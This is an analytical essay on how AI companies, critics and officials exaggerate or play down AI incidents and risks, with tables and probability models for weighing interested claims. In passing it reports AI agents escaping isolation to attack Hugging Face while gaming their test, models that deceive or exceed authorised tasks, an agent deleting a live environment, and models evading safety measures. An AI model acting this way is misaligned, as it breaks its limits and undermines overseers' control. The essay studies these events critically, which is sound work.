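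Companies may gain in other ways too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list easier recruitment, influence over regulation, and less attention to awkward legal questions about copyright and surveillance. They note that news media profit from frightening stories as well. They also urge researchers to test disputed claims where they can, and evidence can bear on several parts of the marketing argument:

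| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The warnings began when companies had something to sell | Few people without a product gave them earlier |
| Warnings attract money | Investment or sales rise because of a warning |
| Warnings are cheap | Companies avoid commitments that would hurt them |
| Warnings divert attention from present harms | People or institutions care less about those harms afterwards |
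| Companies want rules that shut out small rivals | Their proposals weigh most heavily on small firms |

### Who warned before having anything to sell

The idea that AI could cause human extinction is older than the companies now warning of it. I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine able to improve itself might quickly leave human intelligence behind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined in a 2014 book how such a machine might destroy humanity, though neither had an AI product. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and adds that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) points out that he was working on AI's risks by 2016. That was five years before he and others founded Anthropic, although he was already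 in the industry.

This history counts against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their models. They may still use the danger in their marketing, since a company can profit from a belief its founders sincerely hold.

The timing of Amodei's call to slow down is more suspicious than how long he has held his beliefs, but it is weak evidence for either self-interest or sincere concern because it fits both. When campaigners proposed a six-month pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning" the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and a leader benefits if everyone slows down. But the models had also changed a great deal since 2023, and the Hugging Face breach would have given a company in last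 place just as good a reason to speak.

### Whether warnings attract money

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. Swoboda and colleagues saw no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They argue for a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT excited investors and worried researchers at the same time. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Their paper appeared before the share offerings of 2026.

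A better test would be an event study, which measures how a company's share price moves just after an announcement, compared with the rest of the market. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei spoke, so their statements can't be tested this way. The prospectus would also be hard to study, because Anthropic published the extinction warning together with its revenue and losses.

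What companies emphasise when they ask for money is revealing. Karpf mentions that Anthropic was advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. His own research suggests that the industry doesn't use fear to sell to ordinary customers, though executives could still use interviews to frighten investors.

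Some financial journalists expected Anthropic's caution to deter investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted trouble if analysts came to see the company as slow and "too safe". Neither article measured what investors did.

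The marketing argument also conflates warnings about what AI can do with warnings that its developers may be unable to control it. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could break into software better than almost anyone, it was describing an ability that some customers want. Hubinger was describing a defect in what the company is trying to build when he said that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Such candour may still help a company that markets itself as careful, and The State of AI, a website, argues that talk of extinction had long set Anthropic apart from its competitors in this way. But a marketing department would more naturally say that the technology is immensely powerful and under the company's control.

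### What the warnings cost

Coxon quit his job and said he was leaving the industry, so his statement was plainly against his own interest. Hubinger kept his job, but told customers and future shareholders that his employer was not clearly on track to solve its central problem.

Amodei's call required Anthropic to give up less. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, whether or not its competitors did the same. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that METR, unlike bank supervisors, is not backed by the threat of government penalties. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the wider plan should not hurt the leading companies much.

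Anthropic has also avoided some larger sacrifices. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge from its charter to halt development if it could not control the risks. A company whose warnings were insincere would be likely to drop such a pledge, but so might one that believed its warnings and feared less careful competitors, which is the trap Coxon described.

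OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive, because it gave up sales in the middle of a close race with Anthropic. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The delay was short, however, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions could also have done OpenAI more harm than waiting. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes present misbehaviour seriously, but weak evidence of whether its staff expect extinction.

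The warnings also brought legal trouble. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Lawfare had warned that a joint pause might be one of the few kinds of agreement between competitors that American courts treat as illegal whatever the reason for them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

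The subscribers have not proved their case, but they have identified a motive that the marketing argument leaves out. AI companies spend enormous sums to stay ahead of one another. If they all slowed down together and their customers kept paying, they could save money. Such an agreement could be profitable even if the danger that justified it were real, which is a good reason for a government to set the terms.

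A speaker who only wanted to advertise would have had safer ways to do it than issuing these warnings, which politicians and commentators also used against the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders cited them when he announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) told Amodei to "shut up and dribble" and suggested he was the most annoying chief executive in the country.

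### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranks these risks among the most extreme in the history of share offerings.

US securities law requires a company to tell investors about the significant risks it faces, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore tend to include almost anything that might go wrong. After Hubinger had publicly put the odds of extinction at more than one in ten, Anthropic could hardly have left it out of the prospectus, where the company acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization". The warning may also protect the company if a disaster happens, because investors could not then claim they weren't told of the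 risk.

The State of AI points out that Anthropic could talk about extinction at little risk to itself until the subject had to appear in a document that the company's officers and directors sign. Signing makes a false statement riskier, but it adds little credibility to this particular warning, because nobody can easily prove that a danger which "could" arise was never possible.

Anthropic's narrower admissions are more informative. It said that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The first two admissions would worry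 even a buyer of Claude who doesn't believe the extinction warnings.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in the risk-assessment paper *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, on whether such talk draws attention away from present harms. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harm or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

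The experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, but they measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage on governments, funders and newspapers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, expresses the same reservation. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, is mostly about catastrophes, but it is a diversion only if its sponsors would otherwise have spent the time on biased hiring software or stolen images.

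### What rules the companies asked for

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that complex safety rules keep competitors out because Anthropic can afford the staff to follow them and a ten-person start-up cannot. Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose measures that slow the leading AI companies and help small ones, according to Fortune (2026). He also argued in the post, according to a copy kept by The Code, that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it.

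His published proposals mostly support him. The evaluators and limits in the September essay would apply to leading developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei added in November, which include risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Only a company able to automate its research would reach that limit. Audits could hurt a start-up unless the law exempts small firms, as California's SB 53 does, so the charge should be checked against the threshold in each bill. A company may also ask in private for different things than its chief executive asks for in public.

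Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and that an industry should not set its own pace. This version of the charge does not depend on start-ups. A slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Protecting a lead explains the July letter less well, because senior scientists at several competing companies signed it, and most of those companies could not have been in the lead.

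### Have insiders exaggerated the pace of AI?

Extinction warnings depend on AI becoming much more capable, so it matters whether the people who give them have exaggerated its progress before. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much progress.

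Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Company leaders did exaggerate, but the superforecasters were further from the truth. Todd's finding weakens the charge of criti-hype. His organisation encourages people to work on AI risk, so the result suits him, but anyone can check the revenue and the test scores.

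A record of accurate forecasts about AI does not settle the question of extinction. Suppose two people both think it 80 percent likely that AI will surpass people at most work by 2035. One thinks that if this happens, there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI escapes control and kills everyone, and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 400. The first puts the overall risk at 20 percent and the second at 0.2 percent, but they could make identical forecasts about revenue and test scores, so even a perfect record on those would not show which of them was right about control. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate of the same kind, and nobody can build up a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

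Amodei did make one prediction with a shorter deadline. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those at OpenAI could be able to take over the entire internet. This goes well beyond what METR and Redwood Research found, and it should be clearer by September 2027 whether he exaggerated.

### What the critics stand to gain

Serazio applies his own field of study in his article and mentions his latest book. Sasha Luccioni works for a sustainable AI group, and in their paper she and Travis LaCroix ask readers to pay more attention to the kinds of harm such groups study. Karpf often dissects essays by technology executives, and jokes that his readers were waiting for him to "yell about this" one. Nick Clegg doubted the more futuristic warnings while he was head of global affairs at Meta, which was building models that strict rules would have covered.

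People who defend the warnings have interests too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) responds to the suggestion that AI safety research is a scheme to collect money by saying that humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to be easy and the researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but the researchers would be worse off, which was the point of the accusation. The paper also classifies sceptics by their "mistaken thinking", which assumes that they are wrong.

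Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar assumption in the other direction. They define a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. Calling extinction warnings a moral panic therefore assumes that the danger is small, so the label cannot be evidence that it is. Kaufmann lists circular reasoning as a mark of threat inflation, and it is also a flaw in arguments that a threat is inflated.

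As with the missile gap, knowing who profits from a warning does not show whether it is true. That takes evidence about the danger itself. The marketing argument is a good reason not to take an AI company's word for the size of the danger. To show that the danger is small, its proponents would also need evidence that developers can control much more capable systems. Anthropic, which would profit greatly from having such evidence, told its investors that it might be getting worse at measuring such control.

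## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Thirteen claims about AI incidents and dangers, made between 2019 and 2026, fared very differently as more evidence came out:

| Case | Claim, and who made it | What the speaker stood to gain | Distortion | What later evidence showed | Who supplied it | Time from claim to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI: people might misuse the full model | Attention, a name for caution | None shown | Fairly credible text, but no sign of misuse on public forums | OpenAI and outside researchers | 9 months |
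| Cruise crash, 2023 | Cruise: its car hit a woman thrown into its path | Its permit, public trust | Deflation | The car then dragged her about 20 feet | California DMV, then a law firm hired by Cruise and GM | 3 weeks |
| Ransomware, 2025 | MIT Sloan and Safe Security: AI drives 80 percent of attacks | Sales of security software | Inflation | The paper had labelled gangs, not attacks | Independent specialists | 6 months |
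| Child abuse reports, 2025 | News media: 485,000 reports of AI-generated material in half a year | Readers | Inflation | Most came from Amazon's scans of training data, and nearly all of those were false alarms | Amazon | 6 to 9 months |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic: Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Sales of Claude | Inflation in the web summary | AI can run such attacks, but nobody has confirmed the percentage | Anthropic and other companies | Still open |
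| Amazon outage, 2026 | Amazon: "user error, not AI error" | Sales of its coding agent | Deflation, if the press account is right | The agent reportedly chose to delete a live environment | Unnamed sources | About the same time |
| Pentagon designation, 2026 | Defense Department: Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Power over a supplier | Inflation | Anthropic could not reach installed models | Anthropic, in court | 6 months to the ruling |
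| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic: the model beat nearly everyone at finding and exploiting flaws | Reputation before a share sale | None shown for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them | A large advance in exploiting flaws | UK AI Security Institute, Epoch AI | Up to 2 months |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI: very capable models escaped strong isolation | Reputation of its models and staff | Both | Real skill, but also repeated escapes and missed warnings | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | 5 weeks |
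| The same breach | Some critics: OpenAI staged it | Standing as sceptics | Deflation | The break-in was real | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Anthropic: mainly an operational failure | Reputation of Claude | Deflation | Biased reasoning and recklessness by the models | Anthropic | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Meta's test incident, 2026 | Meta: a testing partner's error | Reputation of its models | Too little known | Little | Nobody | Still open |
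| Extinction warnings, 2026 | AI company staff: AI might kill everyone | Valuation, influence over rules | Nobody can yet tell | Nothing decisive | Nobody | Still open |

Companies mostly understated their own failures, while speakers describing an attacker or an enemy mostly exaggerated the danger. Every clear distortion suited the speaker. This is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because nearly every party in the AI debate has some reason to exaggerate and some reason to play down, so an observer can find a motive for either error afterwards.

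The ransomware paper was the only case that outsiders corrected using published material. That took six months, although the faulty labels had been in the paper's footnotes from the first day. Most of the other corrections had to wait for someone who controlled the records, and what they released shaped what everyone else could conclude. In Jackson and Ford (2026), *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that the investigators' understanding of the Hugging Face attack "shifted greatly" during their last visit to OpenAI, when they obtained much fuller data. If the three investigators had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a different explanation.

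### Four claims in one

A public statement about an incident usually combines four claims: that something happened, how serious it was, what caused it, and what people should do about it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a speaker can be right about one and wrong about another.

The reported events had usually happened. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face, and part of Amazon's cloud business did go down. The statistics were less well supported even on this point. Ransomware gangs had carried out the attacks in the MIT paper, and companies had filed the child abuse reports, but in most cases nobody had shown that AI did what the headlines said. The Pentagon's case involved no alleged event, since the government never claimed to have found sabotage.

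Estimates of seriousness moved in both directions. Amazon retracted almost 1.1 million reports, while the Hugging Face breach turned out to be much larger than people had thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) corrected the earlier impression that only one or two agents were responsible, but it overstated the attack's length at six days. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut out the last agents on the 13th. Six days is closer to how long the agents had been using their message board.

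By 20 May, officials in several countries had met banks to discuss the risks of Mythos Preview, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that fears about the model were already "looking overstated a month after its release". But Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so a quiet month was weak evidence that the fears were overstated.

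Causes took longer to establish, and people still repeated early explanations after evidence had contradicted them. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored. A day later, Jackson and Ford still wrote that about 700 agents had attacked "to obtain the answers". Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that clear limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the harm done by one of its models. Without seeing OpenAI's instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether clear limits might also have helped at Hugging Face.

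Hugging Face's chief executive used the breach to argue for open models, Representative Lieu for a kill switch, and Andrea Miotti for a ban on superintelligence. Each had already favoured that remedy, and the evidence about the breach did not show which remedy, if any, was right.

### Inflating the capability and deflating the fault

OpenAI's post of 21 July made its models sound more capable and its own mistakes smaller. The post was an apology, but it included a chart from the UK AI Security Institute comparing how well different models carry out long cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that the breach implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It said the "primary lesson" was that safety needs to keep pace with rapidly improving models. That made the failure sound like a result of technical progress, even though OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet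 in May and the company had kept testing.

Anthropic did something similar in its GTG-1002 report. It opened by calling its safeguards "generally effective", although the hackers had got past them, and described the operation as "highly sophisticated". It acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but still wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may well be true, but Anthropic offered no evidence from other companies' models, and the claim made a failure of its own safeguards look like a problem for the whole industry.

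The two distortions reinforce each other. The more formidable a model or an attacker seems, the less likely readers are to blame the company that failed to stop it.

### True claims with poor evidence

Some claims that were first published with weak evidence later gained support. Anthropic published no technical traces of the GTG-1002 hackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators of compromise. A commentary in SC Media added that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed Anthropic's attribution to China, but accepted that it could still be right. Cases from 2026 supported Anthropic's claim that AI agents could do most of the work of an intrusion, which many critics had found the hardest part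 to believe.

The MIT researchers were also right that criminals were using AI more, even though their 80 percent figure was worthless. In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published detailed evidence about its own test incidents but drew a conclusion that it later withdrew.

### Statistics, victims and officials

The fault in a bad statistic is often in its definitions, where a careful reader can find it, but a misleading account of an event often leaves something out, and readers cannot see what a company has omitted. Cruise's video, for example, looked complete to anyone who did not know what happened next.

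Statistics are harder to replace than accounts of an incident. OpenAI could replace its first account of the Hugging Face breach with a fuller one. After MIT Sloan withdrew the ransomware paper, it gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. But other publications had already repeated the paper's number, and MIT had no correct one to offer them.

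It also mattered whether a victim could check the story. Hugging Face had its own records and published a post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. Forlini found that the post-mortem contained lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text. No victim of GTG-1002 seems to have given a public account. But victims see only part of an attack. Hugging Face at first could not tell whose models had attacked it, and two of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered during tests had not noticed the intrusion.

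An official's claim differs from a company's because people may have to act on it before anyone has tested it. Federal agencies began removing Claude within days of the Pentagon's announcement, and the California judge ruled on the evidence six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic corrected their claims late and incompletely, but their customers had been free to ignore the original ones.

### What never becomes public

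All thirteen claims drew public attention, which most incidents probably do not. Anthropic searched its test records only because OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach, and it might otherwise never have discovered its own incidents.

Security firms similarly filter what the public learns about hacking. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examines 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them by commercial firms and 71 by independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject. The paper argues that firms publish these reports mainly as advertising and therefore favour unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble paying customers. Attacks on small human rights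 groups rarely involve any of these.

The 13 percent figure does not prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Independent researchers set out to study such attacks, so their reports cannot supply that share. A comparison involving a single attacker is more convincing. In one campaign by APT28, a Russian military hacking group, civil society made up 21 percent of the targets and governments 24 percent. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. The 21 percent figure comes from Citizen Lab, a research group that Deibert founded, but two security firms had also found that civil society was among APT28's main targets.

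The study distinguishes exaggeration within a report from the selection of which attacks to report. Even if every report were accurate, the overall picture could be wrong, because readers would learn a great deal about attacks on banks and ministries and very little about attacks on dissidents.

AI companies also affect which problems come to light. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors' policies on flaw reports from outsiders. It found that 36 percent had no policy or reporting channel, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Vendors usually accepted reports about familiar security problems, such as access to other customers' data, but only about 5 percent accepted reports about harmful content, such as misinformation or discrimination. Harmful content accounted for 41 percent of the public incidents that the paper linked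 to these companies.

The study shows that someone who discovers a problem often has no official way to report it to the vendor. It does not show that 36 percent of vendors hide incidents, because these policies cover reports from outsiders and don't govern what a vendor tells the public. Some of those vendors may find and fix flaws themselves.

Journalists' choices also affect which incidents get recorded. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, suspects that the press-based AI Incident Database contains too few cases in which a system did harm simply because of where someone used it. Some harms can't be recorded as a single event. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

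### Why famous cases cannot show which error is more common

Of the thirteen claims, about as many played down a danger as exaggerated one. This is almost no evidence of how common the two errors are, because one is more likely to be discovered than the other.

Suppose interested parties exaggerate 100 incidents and play down another 100. Exaggerations are public, so specialists can challenge them, and perhaps 30 of the 100 become well-known cases. Incidents that a company has played down attract little attention, and perhaps 5 of the 100 become known. An observer would then count six exaggerated incidents for every one played down, although the true numbers were equal. In general, the ratio among known cases is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two discovery rates.

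Nobody knows those rates for AI. They could also favour the opposite error, since an exposed cover-up makes a bigger story than a vendor's bad statistic. Accurate accounts are missing too, because a company that describes a small failure correctly gets little coverage. We therefore cannot tell from famous cases how often interested parties tell the truth.

To find out, researchers would need a sample chosen before anyone knew how the accounts would turn out. They could take every incident that companies had to report to a regulator in a given year and compare each company's first public statement with its records. But few governments collect such reports. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose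 AI, and the European rules were not yet in effect. Voluntary databases cannot replace mandatory reports because they lack the industry's cooperation and often the details needed to learn from an incident.

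## How to weigh a claim from a party who stands to gain

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often interested parties mislead, so readers have to judge each new claim separately, usually before anyone has checked it. They can do this with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability. Economists have also worked out when to believe a speaker who has something to gain.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

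odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a security company announces that criminals are using AI agents to break into hospitals through a flaw in a widely used program. A reader who already thought this 20 percent likely would start with odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The company would almost certainly make the announcement if the claim were true (probability 0.9), but because alarm helps sell its products, it would often make it over a false lead too (probability 0.6). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27 percent.

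Now suppose the program's maker admits the attacks instead. Many companies would keep quiet, so the maker might admit real attacks only half the time (0.5), but it would hardly ever admit to attacks that had not happened (0.02). The likelihood ratio is 25 and the new odds are 6.25, so the reader should now think the claim about 86 percent likely.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often companies make either kind of statement. Varying them shows what a motive does:

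| Statement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from someone with no motive | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69 percent |
| Alarm from a company that sells protection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27 percent |
| No alarm from that company | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6 percent |
| Costly admission | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 86 percent |
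| Admission that also advertises the product | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 38 percent |

A company that gains from raising an alarm is more likely to raise a false one, so its alarms are weaker evidence. But an alarm should lower one's estimate that the claim is true only if the company is more likely to raise it when the claim is false. "They would say that" is therefore a reason to return to one's earlier estimate and look for other evidence. Some people concluded from OpenAI's motives that it had staged the Hugging Face breach, but a motive alone cannot justify that conclusion.

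An admission is persuasive only to the extent that it harms the party making it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its bioweapons filters had not covered some conversations with contractors. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most of the press led with something else. It is hard to see what Anthropic could gain by inventing such a lapse. A company does have something to gain when it admits a breach and praises its model's skill in the same post, so the admission is weaker evidence of the skill than of the breach.

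### Costly actions

Companies also point to what they have given up. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought fitted badly with its warnings, such as making deals for $500 billion in computing and ending its unilateral commitments to pause. Dario Amodei replied with a list of actions that had cost the company money, including delaying Mythos Preview, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of these actions.

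A costly action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been much less likely to take it. Delaying Mythos Preview is weak evidence because a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Refusing customers in China attracts less attention and gives up sales for as long as the policy lasts. But it also fits Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, so it is weak evidence of the company's concern for safety in general.

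### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much information a person who knows the facts can convey to a person who has to act, when the two want somewhat different things. In their model, the informed person can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

Suppose the danger from a software flaw is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the vendor knows the true value, and it wants customers to react as though the danger were 0.1 higher. If customers believed exact figures, the vendor would add 0.1 to each. Customers would learn to subtract it, and the vendor would add more, so customers could not rely on exact figures.

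A vendor that wants customers to overreact to a danger can still inform them by using two vague words. Suppose the vendor wants a reaction 0.1 above the true danger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Customers take "minor" to mean a danger between 0 and 0.3 and react to the average, 0.15. They take "serious" to mean anything from 0.3 to 1 and react to 0.65. The vendor then has no reason to lie. If the true danger is 0.2, it wants a reaction of 0.3, and "minor" gets it closer to that than "serious" would. If the vendor's bias is 0.25 or more, customers learn nothing from it, even with only two words.

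In this example, a vendor that tends to exaggerate uses "minor" for a much narrower range of incidents than "serious", so its reassurances are more informative than its alarms. The model also gives a reason to distrust exact numbers that nobody can check. The 80.83 percent figure in the MIT ransomware paper came with footnotes, so that reason no longer applied once people could check them.

### What silence means

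Companies that cannot safely lie can still withhold information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why doing so can count against them. Suppose AI companies' safety records range evenly from 0, the worst, to 100, and every company knows its own record and can prove it for free. If customers assumed that silent companies averaged 50, every company above 50 would publish its record. The remaining companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst had no reason to. Customers could then take silence as a sign of a very bad record.

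Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if a company may not know its own record. Suppose one company in four doesn't know, and customers can't tell which. Companies scoring below about 33 can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies that don't know their record. Half of the silent companies are hiding a poor record and half have nothing to report, so customers can do no better than rate them all at 33.

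AI companies often do not know what their systems did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed the fourth of its test incidents. Its first search left out a group of transcripts that turned out to have involved internet access. Anthropic said nothing about that incident before August because it did not know about it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

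In Dye's model, companies are ignorant by chance, but a real company can also choose ignorance by keeping few records or not reading them. A duty to report what it knows gives a company more reason to stay ignorant, so that duty works best together with a duty to investigate.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker who does not know what questions to ask can rely on competing speakers, even if none of them is neutral. For this to work, the speakers must be unable to get away with lies, and whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one speaker must both prefer the right choice and have the evidence for it.

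The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic wanted the judge to know that it could not access installed models, and it had the evidence. Hugging Face could disclose the facts of the break-in but not the May and June warnings, because only OpenAI had records of those.

Competitors may also have the same interests. If customers learn that AI agents often exceed their instructions, every company that sells agents loses, so none has much reason to supply the evidence. Rivalry is a better check on claims about which company is worst than on claims about the whole industry.

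### How much sponsorship changes results

Medicine has the best measurements of how financial interests affect evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
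| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The difference is real, but small enough that throwing out sponsored studies would waste much good evidence. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference in findings about whether products worked, and sponsored studies more often adequately kept participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

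Some of the gap may exist because companies test products they already expect to work. The review covers formal studies, which have protocols and reviewers. A company's blog post about its own incident has neither, so its bias could easily be larger, though nobody has measured it. The finding about conclusions applies most directly to AI, since it suggests reading the results before the summary. For example, Anthropic's short web account of the GTG-1002 hackers made Claude look more capable than the full report did.

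### Choosing between experts

Most people cannot judge a dispute about network logs, even if they can see who is paying whom. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) what a layperson can use instead, and suggested five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer each other's objections
- how many other experts agree
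- what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right

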